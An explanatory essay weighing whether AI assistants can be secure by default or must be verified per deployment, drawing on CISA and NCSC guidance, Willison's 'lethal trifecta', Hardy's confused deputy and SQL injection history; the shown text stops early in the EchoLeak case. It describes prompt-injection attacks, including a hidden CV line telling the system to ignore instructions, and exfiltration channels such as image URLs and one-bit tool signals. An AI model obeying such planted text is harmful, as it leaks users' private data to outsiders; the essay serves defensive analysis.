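# Whether AI assistants can be secure by default, or must be verified in each deployment

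## How AI assistants handle data, and what "secure by default" means

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Many assistants can now search a user's mail, open files, browse the web, run code and send messages as well as answer questions. Well-known examples include Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude. An assistant's provider is the company that builds and runs it. An integrator is an organisation that connects the assistant to its own data, tools and users. A deployment is one assistant together with a particular integrator's data, tools, permissions and users.

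Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly shown that an outsider can plant instructions in a web page, email or document that make an assistant reading it send out its user's private data. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) listed cases in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others, and noted that the vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them. Some people conclude that providers must ship assistants that are safe as delivered, while others conclude that nobody can assume an assistant is safe, and that whoever deploys one has to engineer and test that deployment.

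### One request, followed through the parts

A hypothetical firm of 500 people buys a hosted assistant and connects it to its email and shared files. An employee in purchasing asks the assistant what a supplier has written this week about delivery dates.

Ordinary software around the model, called the orchestrator, receives the question first and joins it to a system prompt, a set of standing rules which, as Connell notes in *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works*, the user never sees. The orchestrator then looks for relevant material, a step that Microsoft calls grounding. Copilot can draw on work emails, files, chats and meetings, on the public web, and on anything the user attaches, according to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?*. An assistant reaches such services through links called connectors. Here the mail connector returns the supplier's last four messages,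 and the orchestrator adds them to the question. The model then receives one long text, the full prompt, containing the provider's rules, the employee's question and the supplier's words, one after another.

After the model generates an answer, additional ordinary software processes it. Microsoft says that at this stage Copilot does further lookups, runs security, compliance and privacy checks, and generates commands for the application. Finally, the display window formats the answer and may load images or show links that it contains.

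When a request calls for an action, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out, such as searching the web, sending a message or saving a file. The result goes back into the prompt and the model runs again, sometimes for many rounds. If the task involves code, the assistant runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain any damage. Some assistants also have a memory that carries material from one conversation into the next. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) covers systems of this kind, which plan and act without a person approving each step. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and they warn that tools, external data sources and memory all give attackers more ways in.

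According to Microsoft's description of Copilot's architecture, the assistant retrieves only what the signed-in user is already allowed to see, so a purchasing employee cannot use it to read the finance director's mail. This rule protects each employee's data from other employees, but it gives much less protection against an outsider whose text reaches the finance director's session, because the assistant works there with the finance director's permissions.

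### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means planting text in material the assistant reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a harmless example. A recruiter asks an assistant to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV that tells the system to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter doesn't see the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the CV and may recommend the interview.

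Developers largely solved a similar problem in older software. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a badly written site runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the visitor's text to the database separately, so that it is never interpreted as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as content. Developers can label outside text, train models to give it less weight, or screen it for suspicious phrases. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks, and he doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

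The planted text needs no special format. Microsoft (2025), explaining its own defences, notes that an injection can be in a plain text file, an email, a shared document, the output of a tool, or an image if the model accepts images. Developers put outside text into a prompt so that it will influence the answer, and much of that influence is harmless, so Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend.

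### What a data theft needs

An attacker can use an injected instruction to steal data only when the assistant has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can communicate externally in a way the attacker can observe. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". In the firm, the mail and file connectors provide access to private data, and the mail connector also brings in untrusted content, since anyone who knows an employee's address can write to it.

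The remaining condition, an outbound channel, is easy to overlook, because many such channels exist for other purposes. Microsoft describes several:

- The display loads an image from an outside server, and the address it requests contains the stolen data. The user does not have to click anything, which makes this a zero-click attack.
- The answer contains a link with data in its address, and the theft succeeds if the user follows it.
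- A tool with legitimate write access, for example to a public code repository, publishes the data.
- An attacker who can observe whether the assistant used a certain tool learns one bit of information from each call or absence of a call.

This kind of theft fails if any one of the conditions is missing. Willison generally finds the outbound channel the easiest to remove, since an assistant without private data or outside content loses most of its use. But closing every channel is harder than closing the obvious ones, as the one-bit example suggests. Closing them all also doesn't prevent other harms. A planted sentence may still alter the summary, for example, so that the assistant gives the purchasing employee a false delivery date.

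### Who controls what in the firm

Microsoft's guidance on shared responsibility for AI divides an AI system into a platform (the model and its infrastructure), an application (the product around the model) and usage (what people do with it). It generally assigns each security duty to whoever performs the task. For the firm of 500, which buys a finished product, the duties are divided roughly as follows.

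| Part of the deployment | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Model, system prompt, input and output filters | Provider |
| Orchestrator, sandbox, display | Provider |
| Default settings | Provider chooses them; the firm can change those that the provider exposes |
| Connectors and tools | Provider or a third party builds them; the firm switches them on |
| Permissions on mail and files | Firm |
| User accounts, devices, staff training | Firm |
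| Incoming emails, attachments, shared documents, web pages | Neither: outsiders write them |

Attacks start with the text in the last row, which strangers write. The firm can filter its mail and the provider can screen text before it reaches the model, but neither controls what strangers send.

Responsibility for prompt injection is harder to assign than the table shows. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, a training text, lists prompt injection among the risks that customers typically handle, through input validation, access controls and monitoring. That advice suits a company that builds its own application on a rented model. The firm of 500 can restrict access and read logs, but the provider's software adds the email to the prompt, and the firm cannot insert a check at that step unless the provider offers one. By Microsoft's own principle that whoever performs a task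 is responsible for it, much of the input validation would then fall to the provider.

### What "secure by default" means

The phrase "secure by default" comes from general software security. *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries, defines secure-by-default products as "resilient against prevalent exploitation techniques out of the box without additional charge". For an AI assistant, this means being protected against likely attacks as delivered, with no action or expertise needed from the customer.

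"Secure by design" concerns how the manufacturer builds the product. It covers assessing threats before development starts, removing the root causes of flaws and putting several layers of defence between an attacker and the data. Parameterised queries are an example. CISA's *Secure Your Products* advises manufacturers both to design products to minimise flaws and to sell them with safe default settings. But the UK Ministry of Justice's *Secure by Default* reproduces older NCSC principles that use "secure by default" to mean building security in from the beginning and maintaining it for the product's lifetime, which CISA would call secure by design.

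A product can have a well-designed protection that is off by default. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, an optional setting that limits outbound network requests so that an injected instruction has fewer ways to send data out. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode suits people at elevated risk and reduces functionality. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, welcomed it, and inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's ordinary settings do not robustly protect against a sufficiently determined attacker. He may well be right, but CISA's definition requires only resistance to prevalent techniques. Whether ChatGPT's ordinary settings meet that definition depends on how common data theft by injection is or will soon become.

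Secure by default also does not mean free of flaws. CISA says that even secure-by-design products "will continue to suffer vulnerabilities". Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an assistant for general office work, by default allows outbound web traffic only to a fixed list of addresses. This default is protective, but researchers still found a way to send files out through an address on the list. One such flaw does not refute a claim of security by default. A long run of flaws with the same root cause would be much stronger evidence against it, because CISA traces a large share of vulnerabilities to a small set of root causes and expects manufacturers to remove those causes.

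A product that is secure by default can still be unsafe in some configurations. CISA expects customers to change settings, and asks manufacturers to warn them when a change increases their risk. It proposes replacing the usual hardening guides, which leave customers to make an unsafe product safe, with "loosening guides", which explain the danger of each departure from the safe state. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also says customers should learn the risks of what they buy and operate.

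This last distinction is hard to apply to assistants. A customer can get full use of a router or a database without changing its default settings. An assistant with nothing connected to it is quite safe but of little use to a firm that bought it to work on mail and files. If "as delivered" describes the product before anyone connects anything, almost any assistant could qualify as secure by default. The claim is meaningful only if it covers the assistant after the firm has made the ordinary connections that the provider advertises. How far it should also cover unusual connections is debatable. Willison thinks that vendors cannot protect users who combine tools from different sources.

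### What counts as verification

Per-deployment verification means checking that a particular deployment has its stated security properties, and checking again when the deployment changes. The properties have to be stated because nobody can verify that a system is "secure" in general. For example, a firm could try to verify that no text in an incoming email can cause the contents of a file to leave the firm unless an employee approves the transfer.

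People use "verified" for at least three kinds of evidence. The strongest is proof, an argument from the system's construction that covers every possible input, including attacks nobody has thought of. What Microsoft calls a deterministic defence is close to this, because it guarantees that a particular attack fails whatever the model outputs, while a probabilistic defence only lowers the chance of success. For example, if the display's code blocks every image from an outside server, and the code is correct, the image channel is closed, but the guarantee doesn't cover other channels.

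Testing means attacking the deployment and counting how many attacks succeed. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* quotes the agencies behind the 2026 guidance on agents as saying that agents need "more thorough evaluations" than language models alone, with adversarial tests and simulated environments. Even if 300 independent attempts all fail, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 1%, and only for attacks like the ones tried. Suppose the true rate is 1% and an attacker sends one planted email to each of the firm's 500 employees, whose assistants read them all. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or more than 99%. Identical emails to the same model are not really independent, so the true chance would be lower, but an attacker can vary the wording.

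In a review, a person checks code, settings, permissions or documents against a list of requirements. A reviewer at the firm may notice that a salary folder is open to all staff, or that someone has switched on a connector nobody uses, but reading settings will not show how the model responds to a cleverly worded email.

Any of these kinds of evidence can go out of date. A test result from March may no longer apply if the firm has since added a connector or the provider has replaced the model, which can happen without the firm doing anything.

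Some security properties seem possible to guarantee for every customer. A provider can write retrieval software that never returns a document the signed-in user may not open, and this holds for the firm of 500 as for any other customer. Whether the user *should* be able to open the document depends on permissions that only the firm can set. Resistance to injected instructions is harder to classify, because the provider trains the model but the consequences of a failure depend on what the firm has connected to it. The two sides therefore disagree about which security properties a provider can guarantee for every customer and which depend on the deployment, and this has to be considered separately for each property.

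## The case for making security the provider's job

The argument that assistants should be secure by default rests on guidance that government agencies wrote for software in general. CISA and its partners published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* in April 2023 and expanded it that October. They ask manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes, to be far more open than usual about their flaws and methods, and to put senior executives in charge of the effort.

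Most of the case depends on the word "outcomes", which means what happens to the customer rather than what the manufacturer spent or intended. Suppose the firm of 500 loses a price list because its assistant loaded an image whose address contained the data, and the provider offered a setting that blocks such images but left it off by default. The provider could reply that the firm failed to follow the security guide. CISA objects to such replies and wants the manufacturer to explain whether the setting would have prevented the theft, and to consider turning it on by default at no charge.

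CISA extended the October text to makers of AI systems and models, but said some practices may need to be modified for them. Two of its staff, Lai and Spring, had already argued that August, in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, that AI is a type of software and should be secure out of the box with little or no configuration. They want this for "every model, every system, every time". In November CISA (2023) and the UK's NCSC released guidelines, endorsed by 23 cybersecurity organisations, that apply the same principles to AI development.

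### Why the provider is better placed

When customers run software themselves, a fix helps only those who install it. *What CISA's new cyber strategy means for how you ship software*, an article by GitLab, which sells tools for this work, cites figures from Verizon's 2026 breach report. Organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a vulnerability that attackers were known to be exploiting, and they fully fixed only 26% of them. With a hosted assistant, every customer, even one who never heard of the flaw, gets the fix when the provider updates its own servers.

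The provider can also remove a whole class of flaws, which no customer can do. CISA complains that manufacturers often repair only one place where a program mishandles input, and researchers then find other paths through the code that lack the repair. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) notes that removing the cause everywhere also removes bugs that nobody has found yet. According to the CISA review it covers, 41.5% of the entries in the agency's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities belong to types that have been among the 25 most dangerous weaknesses nearly every year since 2019.

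A provider's mistake reaches every customer as quickly as a fix does, but a firm that buys a hosted product has that exposure whether or not it runs its own tests.

Testing an assistant properly takes people who know how to attack one, and the firm of 500 may well employ nobody who does. CISA describes small and medium-sized organisations as short of expertise, funding and time, and contrasts them with the relatively few manufacturers, whose security investments "will scale". If 10,000 firms each tested the same assistant for 40 hours, the total would be 400,000 hours, more than 200 years of full-time work for one person, and most of it would repeat attacks other firms had already tried. A provider could test much more deeply in a tenth of that time. The saving shrinks where firms' connectors and permissions differ, because less of their testing is duplicated.

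Customers also tend to keep the settings they receive. CISA reports that many organisations leave their products insecure because they are unaware of hardening guides, and that many administrators have not protected their accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Customers who find a guide may lack the experience to follow it, and some guides are ineffective even when customers follow them faithfully, because the engineers who wrote them did not know how attackers work. CISA gives no figures for these observations, but it wants manufacturers to run field tests to see whether customers apply the guides correctly and whether the protections resist real attacks. Ideally, CISA says, products would behave securely without needing a security setting.

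CISA applies the same reasoning to price, comparing security features to seatbelts, whose cost is part of the price of every car. Some manufacturers have defended charging extra for these features by saying that few customers request them. CISA answers that few customers will call to complain either, and that not all of them understand what the features are for.

The firm also cannot see the system prompt, the filters or the code that assembles the full prompt. A tester there can send hostile emails and read the answers, but when an attack fails she cannot tell whether a filter caught it, the model ignored it, or the search step never picked up the email. The next attempt's chance of success depends on which of these happened. The provider can inspect each step, and it can use what it learns from an attack on one customer to protect the others. CISA asks cloud services to supply security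 logs at no extra charge and to publish their threat models and statistics on their internal controls, which would narrow this gap. But logs are useful only to a customer with someone who can read them, and that expertise is in short supply.

### SQL injection as a precedent

The best historical evidence for this side is the decline of SQL injection. The remedy is parameterised queries, which developers usually implement as prepared statements. The site first sends the database a command with a gap in it, and the database works out the command's structure before it receives the visitor's text. The text can then only fill the gap.

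This protection existed well before it had much effect. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s. MySQL, a widely used database, gained prepared statements in 2004, according to CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024). By 2007 security specialists were calling the flaw "unforgivable". Yet David C writes that attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL was central to many websites and few had dealt with the risk. He says SQL injection is now rare in websites because a decade of compromises and data leaks led to better defaults and approaches.

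On this account, SQL injection attacks continued for at least six years while developers had to know about the remedy, parameterised queries, and choose to use it. The attacks declined once web frameworks, the ready-made code on which developers build sites, began producing parameterised queries in ordinary use, which protected even developers who had never heard of SQL injection. CISA and the FBI recommend that manufacturers take the same approach, with development libraries that make the secure option the default and automatic checks when a programmer submits new code.

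SQL injection has declined but not disappeared. David C describes the decline in websites and gives no figures for it. In 2024, CISA and the FBI still called SQL injection a prevalent class of vulnerability in commercial software products. It also ranked second on the 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, which MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, compiled from over 39,000 vulnerability records, according to Agilicus' *Why we are still patching the same vulnerabilities*. These findings are compatible with a decline across websites, because a vulnerability record counts once whether ten sites or a million run the faulty code. But they show that, even with a secure default, some vulnerabilities remain wherever developers can still build a command the old way.

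That remainder can do great harm. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p exploited SQL injection flaws in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, and stole data from its users. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) reports the security company Emsisoft's count of 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million people. The case is evidence that defaults had not eliminated SQL injection. It also supports the view that the manufacturer is the right party to act, since the flaws were in the manufacturer's code and none of those organisations could have rewritten it.

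Providers of assistants have one advantage over the web developers of 2010, who had to fix SQL injection separately on a huge number of sites. A hosted assistant has one orchestrator, so one company controls how outside text enters every customer's prompts. If that company had a dependable protection, it could apply it for all customers at once. Firms that build their own applications on a rented model are much more like the web developers, and would need the protection in the tools they build with.

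### Amazon's storage buckets

A more recent precedent comes from cloud storage. Customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, keep files in containers called buckets. Buckets have always been private by default, but an owner can grant too much access. In 2018 AWS added a setting called Block Public Access, which prevents owners from opening a bucket to the public. The setting was on by default only for buckets created through the web console, and customers who created buckets with scripts or other software had to turn it on.

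AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) told customers that from April 2023 the block on public access would apply to every new bucket, however they created it. Trying to make such a bucket public now produces an error until the owner deletes the block (AWS, *Heads-Up*). The rollout began on 5 April 2023, and AWS (2023) reported on 28 April that it had reached every region.

A setting that had been optional for many customers for more than four years became the default for all new buckets in about three weeks, and customers didn't have to do anything. But AWS left existing buckets unchanged, and its announcements contain no figures on how many leaks the new default prevented. The episode is good evidence that a large provider can change a default for everyone, but weaker evidence of how much the change helps.

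A provider of assistants could treat outbound channels in the same way, so that an administrator would have to deliberately allow the assistant to send anything to an unfamiliar address. Customers would probably give up more than they did with storage. AWS could say that most applications do not need public buckets, but many people buy an assistant so that it will browse the web and work with outside services. They would lose some of that, as users of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode do.

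### What the position has to show

Supporters of provider responsibility, like CISA, need not promise flawless products. The agency warns against judging a manufacturer by its number of published flaws, because a company that looks harder will find and disclose more. A better measure is whether a class of flaws goes away. Customers also keep some duties. CISA leaves it to their senior executives to weigh security against other business needs, and it tells buyers of cloud services to learn which tasks are theirs.

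It is doubtful that providers will act without compulsion. CISA's guidelines are voluntary, though Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) reported that people saw them as a step towards making manufacturers liable for flaws. More than 200 manufacturers have joined the pledge on CISA's *Secure by Design* page, which commits them to a good-faith effort towards seven goals. Help Net Security judges that years of such pledges have underdelivered, and points out that CISA's latest review does not address why. CISA hopes that buyers will press providers by writing security into their contracts, but a firm of 500 has little leverage over a company the size of Microsoft. This record is much better evidence of what providers will do unprompted than of what they could do.

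The technical burden is heavier, because this side has to show that language models can have a default comparable to parameterised queries, which work whatever the visitor types. Such a default would have to hold against any wording, need nothing from the customer, and leave the assistant able to do the work it was bought for. Filters that look for suspicious phrases don't meet the doctrine's own standard. The equivalent technique for SQL is cleaning up input before use, which CISA and the FBI describe as brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often possible to bypass. David C has the same objection to blocking known bad phrases in prompts, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

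Lai and Spring accepted in 2023 that ordinary security practice would leave some AI-specific problems unsolved, such as inputs designed to make a car's vision system misclassify what it sees. They argued that these problems matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, since an attacker who can break in by familiar means does not need unusual ones. This argument is sound for much of an assistant. The display that loads images, the rules on which addresses the sandbox may contact and the permission checks on retrieved files are conventional code, which a provider can secure for every customer by conventional methods. But the argument does not fit prompt injection, which an attacker can attempt simply by sending an email.

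Even if models never separate instructions from data, a provider could place the guarantee outside the model, in ordinary software that limits what a manipulated model can do. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich have tried this with a design called CaMeL. If such software reliably prevented private data from leaking, and worked with the mail and file connectors that the firm of 500 actually uses, providers could turn it on by default. For data theft, at least, it would be a built-in defence comparable to the parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection.

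## The case for verifying each deployment

In March 2026 the security company Check Point wrote that "AI tools should not be assumed secure by default". Its researchers had found a flaw in ChatGPT that let a single malicious prompt silently send a user's messages and files to an attacker. OpenAI had deployed a full fix on 20 February, and there was no indication that anyone had exploited the flaw. Check Point still argued that organisations, having learned not to trust cloud providers blindly, should treat AI vendors the same way and add an independent layer of security on top of the vendor's own.

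Check Point sells such layers, and its post ends by recommending them. The flaw is a fairly weak argument for buying them. A product that inspects traffic between a firm and ChatGPT might have stopped the malicious prompt or the upload of a sensitive file, but it could not have detected the theft itself, because the data left from OpenAI's servers. OpenAI fixed the flaw for every customer at once, as supporters of provider responsibility would expect.

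The comparison with cloud vendors is better, but it doesn't clearly support either side. Owners of Amazon's storage buckets had good reason to check their own settings, but Amazon later protected all new buckets by changing a default.

The rest of the case has two premises that don't depend on Check Point's claims: language models process text in the way the NCSC, a government agency, has described, and firms connect their assistants to different data and tools.

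### The confused deputy

The NCSC's argument uses an idea from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

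The compiler had permission to change the billing file, and it used that permission on behalf of a customer who had none. It was a deputy because it acted for others while holding authority of its own, and it was confused because it had no way to keep its authority separate from theirs.

Hardy considered making the compiler check file names, but the directory held other sensitive files, and some people had legitimate reasons to write there. The company's rules for opening files grew until they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Loosening the rules created holes in secure programs, and tightening them broke working ones. His solution was the capability, an object that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging output would have to supply a capability for the file it would be written to,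 and an ordinary customer would have none for the billing file.

An assistant that reads the finance director's mail is much like the compiler, because it acts with the director's permissions while processing text from strangers. But the compiler wrote statistics in one step and debugging output in another, so a programmer could attach the right permission to each. A language model generates a tool call from everything in the prompt at once, and nothing in the call reliably shows whose instructions led to it.

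### The NCSC's argument

David C starts from the fact that a model only predicts the next token and enforces no boundary between instructions and data. Older technologies do enforce one. A database engine carries out commands but only stores or compares values, and some ARM processors tag memory by purpose and enforce the tags. Engineers could build dependable defences on these distinctions.

He finds no such difference inside a language model, so he sees no counterpart to the parameterised query and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but an organisation using a language model can only make attacks succeed less often and do less harm. It has to manage the remaining risk through design, construction and operation. He adds that no product or appliance can fully remove that risk, which applies to both Check Point's and OpenAI's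 products.

Other researchers support the middle of this argument. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes markers around outside text as useful, but says that they "do not create a hard security boundary". *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent all text in the same way and have no enforced separation. The proof combines three results:

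- The model cannot reliably recover where a piece of text came from, because it represents text from every source in the same form.
- Outside text influences the computations that determine what the model does next.
- Training on a finite number of examples cannot guarantee that the model will treat every possible rewording of an attack alike.

Even if the proof is correct, it shows only that a model can't resist every attack. It would apply equally to a model that fails against one attack in ten and to one that fails against one in a billion. Under CISA's definition, a product that is secure by default resists prevalent techniques, which the second model might well do. The proof also covers only models built in a certain way. The same paper calls for new architectures that separate instructions from data, and the survey lists several possibilities, such as blocks of text that the model cannot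 execute and mechanisms that track where each passage came from. David C makes a weaker claim than the proof, since he only doubts that a full fix is possible, and he is describing current models.

A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still need other protection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt the details of an action even when the model obeys no outside instruction. Suppose a thief poses as a supplier and emails an employee a false bank account number. If the employee asks the assistant to fill in the payment form from the email, the assistant follows only the employee's instruction, but the money still goes to the thief. Parameterised queries have the same limit, since they don't stop a database from storing a false account number.

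It is uncertain how much risk remains in the best current products. Willison has long held that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. In August 2026 he discussed a test that Anthropic had commissioned of Claude Code, its assistant for programmers, in which none of 720 injection attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded. He said he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation. If attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the result is closer to 72 independent trials, which would rule out only success rates above about 4%. The test also covered a programming assistant, so a firm that connects a different assistant to its mail and files cannot assume the result applies.

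### Why the deployment matters

The NCSC's argument implies that every deployment carries some risk. The case for every firm verifying its own deployment also needs the premise that the harm from a successful injection depends on what the firm has connected to the assistant. If the risk were the same everywhere, the provider could measure it once and publish the result.

Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to send the newest spreadsheet to an outside address. One company uses an assistant only to summarise public web pages, and the assistant has no access to files and cannot send anything. Even if the model obeys the instruction, the worst result is a strange summary. The firm of 500 has connected the same assistant to its shared files and allowed it to send mail, so the same instruction could make it send the firm's price list to an attacker. If the firm lets the assistant send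 mail only to colleagues, the theft by email fails, though the attacker may find another outbound channel. The model and the instruction are the same in all three cases. David C advises designers to assume that an injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools.

In Hardy's story, the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy says that it "became wrong" when Tymshare let the compiler write in its home directory, though nobody had changed the part that wrote debugging output. A sound test result from before that change would no longer have applied. A firm that adds a connector to a tested assistant is in the same situation.

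Willison argues that tools that are reasonable alone can be unsafe together. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to assistants, encourages people to combine tools from different sources. One tool may read private documents, another may bring in text from strangers, and a third may contact an outside server, which completes what he calls the lethal trifecta. A single tool can also have all three abilities. GitHub's official MCP connector could read both private code repositories and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could submit changes in a way that exposed private data. He says people who mix tools themselves can stay safe only by avoiding the full trifecta.

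Connectors can be combined in too many ways for a provider to test them all. A customer who can switch each of 20 connectors on or off has 2<sup>20</sup>, or more than a million, possible configurations. The provider could instead record which of the three conditions each connector supplies and refuse any set that supplies all three. But an ordinary mail connector supplies all three by itself, so the provider would have to forbid it or split it, for example by letting the assistant read mail but not send it. The provider would also need accurate information about connectors that other companies write and update.

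### Two kinds of context

Several researchers have put the argument from context in more general terms. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines security as "a relational property between an action and a context", so that a database query may be routine stock-checking or unauthorised access depending on who started it. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) asks four questions of every action:

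- Does the source of the command have the authority to give it?
- Has someone with authority approved the overall objective?
- Does this action serve the current task?
- Does the flow of information respect the limits on who may see what?

If a sales manager at the firm asks the assistant to email the price list to a customer, the answers may all be yes. If a supplier asks for the same thing by email while an employee is checking delivery dates, the supplier has no authority to command the assistant and nobody has approved the objective. Both requests could produce the same tool call, down to the recipient's address.

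This argument is convincing about individual actions, but their context changes between requests within a single deployment. A test in March cannot establish whether a particular email in June was authorised, so something has to check when the assistant acts. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, give the example of deleting an email, which may or may not be appropriate depending on its content, the user's goal and whether the account is for work. They propose software that generates a security policy for each purpose as it arises, in a form that a person can check. A provider could build this software into an assistant for all its customers.

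The argument from context is therefore mainly a reason to verify the facts about each deployment that stay the same between requests, such as which folders the assistant can open, which tools it has and which addresses it can reach. These facts differ between firms, and each firm controls many of them.

In August 2026 the NCSC gave interim advice on securing AI agents. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it told organisations to work out before deployment what could go wrong with an agent's prompts, tools, networks and services, and to reassess regularly how much autonomy the agent should have. It also told them not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model or the software framework around it, because attackers can bypass these and they may be insufficient where the risk is higher. This is the most direct official support for verifying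 each deployment, and unlike Check Point's advice, it doesn't depend on buying a security product.

### Verification has to be able to answer no

Verifying an assistant requires a firm to be willing not to deploy it if the tests go badly. David C writes that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it "may not be a good use case ...". The NCSC repeated the point in guidance reported by Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, saying that an agent whose actions an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment". The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive tasks, including dropping those of little value.

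The same rate of successful attacks can be acceptable for one use of an assistant and unacceptable for another, even within one firm. To use invented figures, suppose a firm receives 2,000 malicious emails a year and one in 10,000 succeeds, or one every five years on average. The firm could probably accept that rate if the assistant only summarises mail, since a success might produce a false delivery date. But it should not let the assistant change suppliers' bank details without approval, because one success could divert a very large payment. The average is also optimistic, since an attacker who finds wording that works will send it again.

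A firm can often refuse part of a use and keep the rest. David C mentions a simple rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing a party's information drops to that party's privileges. After reading a supplier's email, the assistant could do only what the supplier could do, so it couldn't open the price list. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* notes that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* summarises the NCSC's milder interim advice, which is that organisations should add safeguards where the consequences of failure exceed what they can tolerate.

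Refusing a use also carries risk, because employees may turn to assistants that the firm has not checked. Microsoft research cited by the NCSC found that 71% of UK employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. The NCSC expects more of this where a firm's policies fail to meet business needs. A firm that refuses a use should therefore try to offer a safer way to do the same work.

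### From the model to the system

Because nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, it is fair to conclude that a model on its own cannot be secure by default, if "secure" means a guarantee against any wording. The same conclusion does not follow for the assistant that customers buy, because the ordinary software around its model can block a tool call that would send a file to an outside address.

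David C himself recommends this approach. He wants designers to focus on deterministic safeguards outside the model and cites the CaMeL design as an early example. His argument leaves open whether the provider or the customer should supply these safeguards, so it is compatible with a provider switching them on for everyone.

Hardy's case also supports this reading. Finding the compiler's fault by inspection would have meant examining every situation in which it wrote a file, and Hardy says that even then it was not clear what to do. He concluded that the operating system had to be based on capabilities. That is a design change by the people who built the system, which is closer to CISA's position than to Check Point's.

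The firm would still have to do some of the work. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) argues that enforcement outside the model is useful only if the policy accounts for context. A rule about destinations can stop an assistant from contacting an unapproved server, but not from sending too much information to an approved one. For example, medical details appropriate for a health service are not appropriate for a restaurant-booking service. A provider could block unfamiliar recipients for all its customers, but only the firm can decide whether a supplier it has approved for questions about deliveries may also receive the firm's price list.

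## What the record of vulnerabilities in Copilot and ChatGPT shows

Microsoft's Copilot products and ChatGPT partly test both positions, because outside researchers have attacked them repeatedly and the providers have repaired what the researchers reported. A repair that removes the cause of a flaw should force the next successful attack to exploit a different cause, so if researchers keep getting in and out by the same routes, the repairs have probably blocked only individual attacks.

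Copilot Personal is Microsoft's assistant for consumers. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the firm of 500 might buy, searches the firm's mail, files and chats. A flaw that Microsoft acknowledges usually gets a severity score out of 10 and a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The score is based on how the attack works and what it exposes, not on how likely anyone is to carry it out.

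### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025 and told Microsoft. They withheld the details until Microsoft had dealt with the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft had fixed the flaw by 11 June, when Willison (2025) wrote about it, so the fix took up to five months. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* gives EchoLeak's severity score as 9.3.

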